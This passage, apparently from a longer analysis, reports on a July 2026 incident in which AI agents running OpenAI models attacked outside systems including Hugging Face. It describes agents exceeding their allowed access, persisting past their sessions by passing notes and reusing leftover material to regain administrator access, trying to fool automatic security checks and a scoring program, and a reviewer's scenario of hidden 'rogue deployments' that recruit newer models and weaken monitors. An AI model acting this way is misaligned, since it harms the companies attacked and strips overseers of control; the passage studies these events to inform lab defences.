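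The agents did try to preserve their work. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and far more computing time left. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to an internal service. The earlier agents' access had outlasted them, though nobody had copied any weights. A lab that guards only its weights would miss this, so labs also have to clear out what agents leave in shared systems.

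The attack also shows how much the agents depended on OpenAI. They ran commands on other companies' servers, but the models themselves ran on OpenAI's computers. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that an AI analysis had ranked as the main coordinators. The reviewers think something outside the agents ended their runs, though they don't know what. Activity then fell sharply, and Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day. A system with its own weights and computing power elsewhere could have kept running.

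The agents made little effort to hide from people. They often tried to get past automatic security checks and spent a lot of time thinking about how to fool the scoring program, but the reviewers found only rare and weak signs of reasoning about deceiving humans. The agents went unnoticed for so long mostly because OpenAI did not recognise what it was seeing. Agents that were trying to stay hidden might have been much harder to find.

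How likely this is to happen again depends partly on how a company runs its models. The agents in the incident had few safeguards and were allowed to do a very large amount of reasoning, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to join the others. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and software from its own coding product cut the tendency to attack outside systems to less than 1% of the earlier rate. This is encouraging for customers, but labs often test new models without those protections.

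Agents could also be dangerous without leaving the lab. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026), one of the reviewers, gives her personal view that future agents might try hard to maintain a "rogue deployment" inside an AI company, meaning they keep running there in secret. She expects leading models to be able to set one up within about six months of the late-August incident report. The agents could then recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to catch them.

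Her timing is a guess based largely on how much worse this incident was than earlier ones. But the scenario is plausible, because a model inside a lab already has most of what self-exfiltration requires. The weights and computers are there, the lab pays for them, and nothing large has to cross the network. The model would still have to avoid shutdown, which should be harder inside a company that can inspect every machine it owns. OpenAI had that ability in July, though, and still took 11 days to realise that it needed to use it. An egress limit can't stop agents that stay on the lab's own computers, so a lab also has to keep track of what is running on them.
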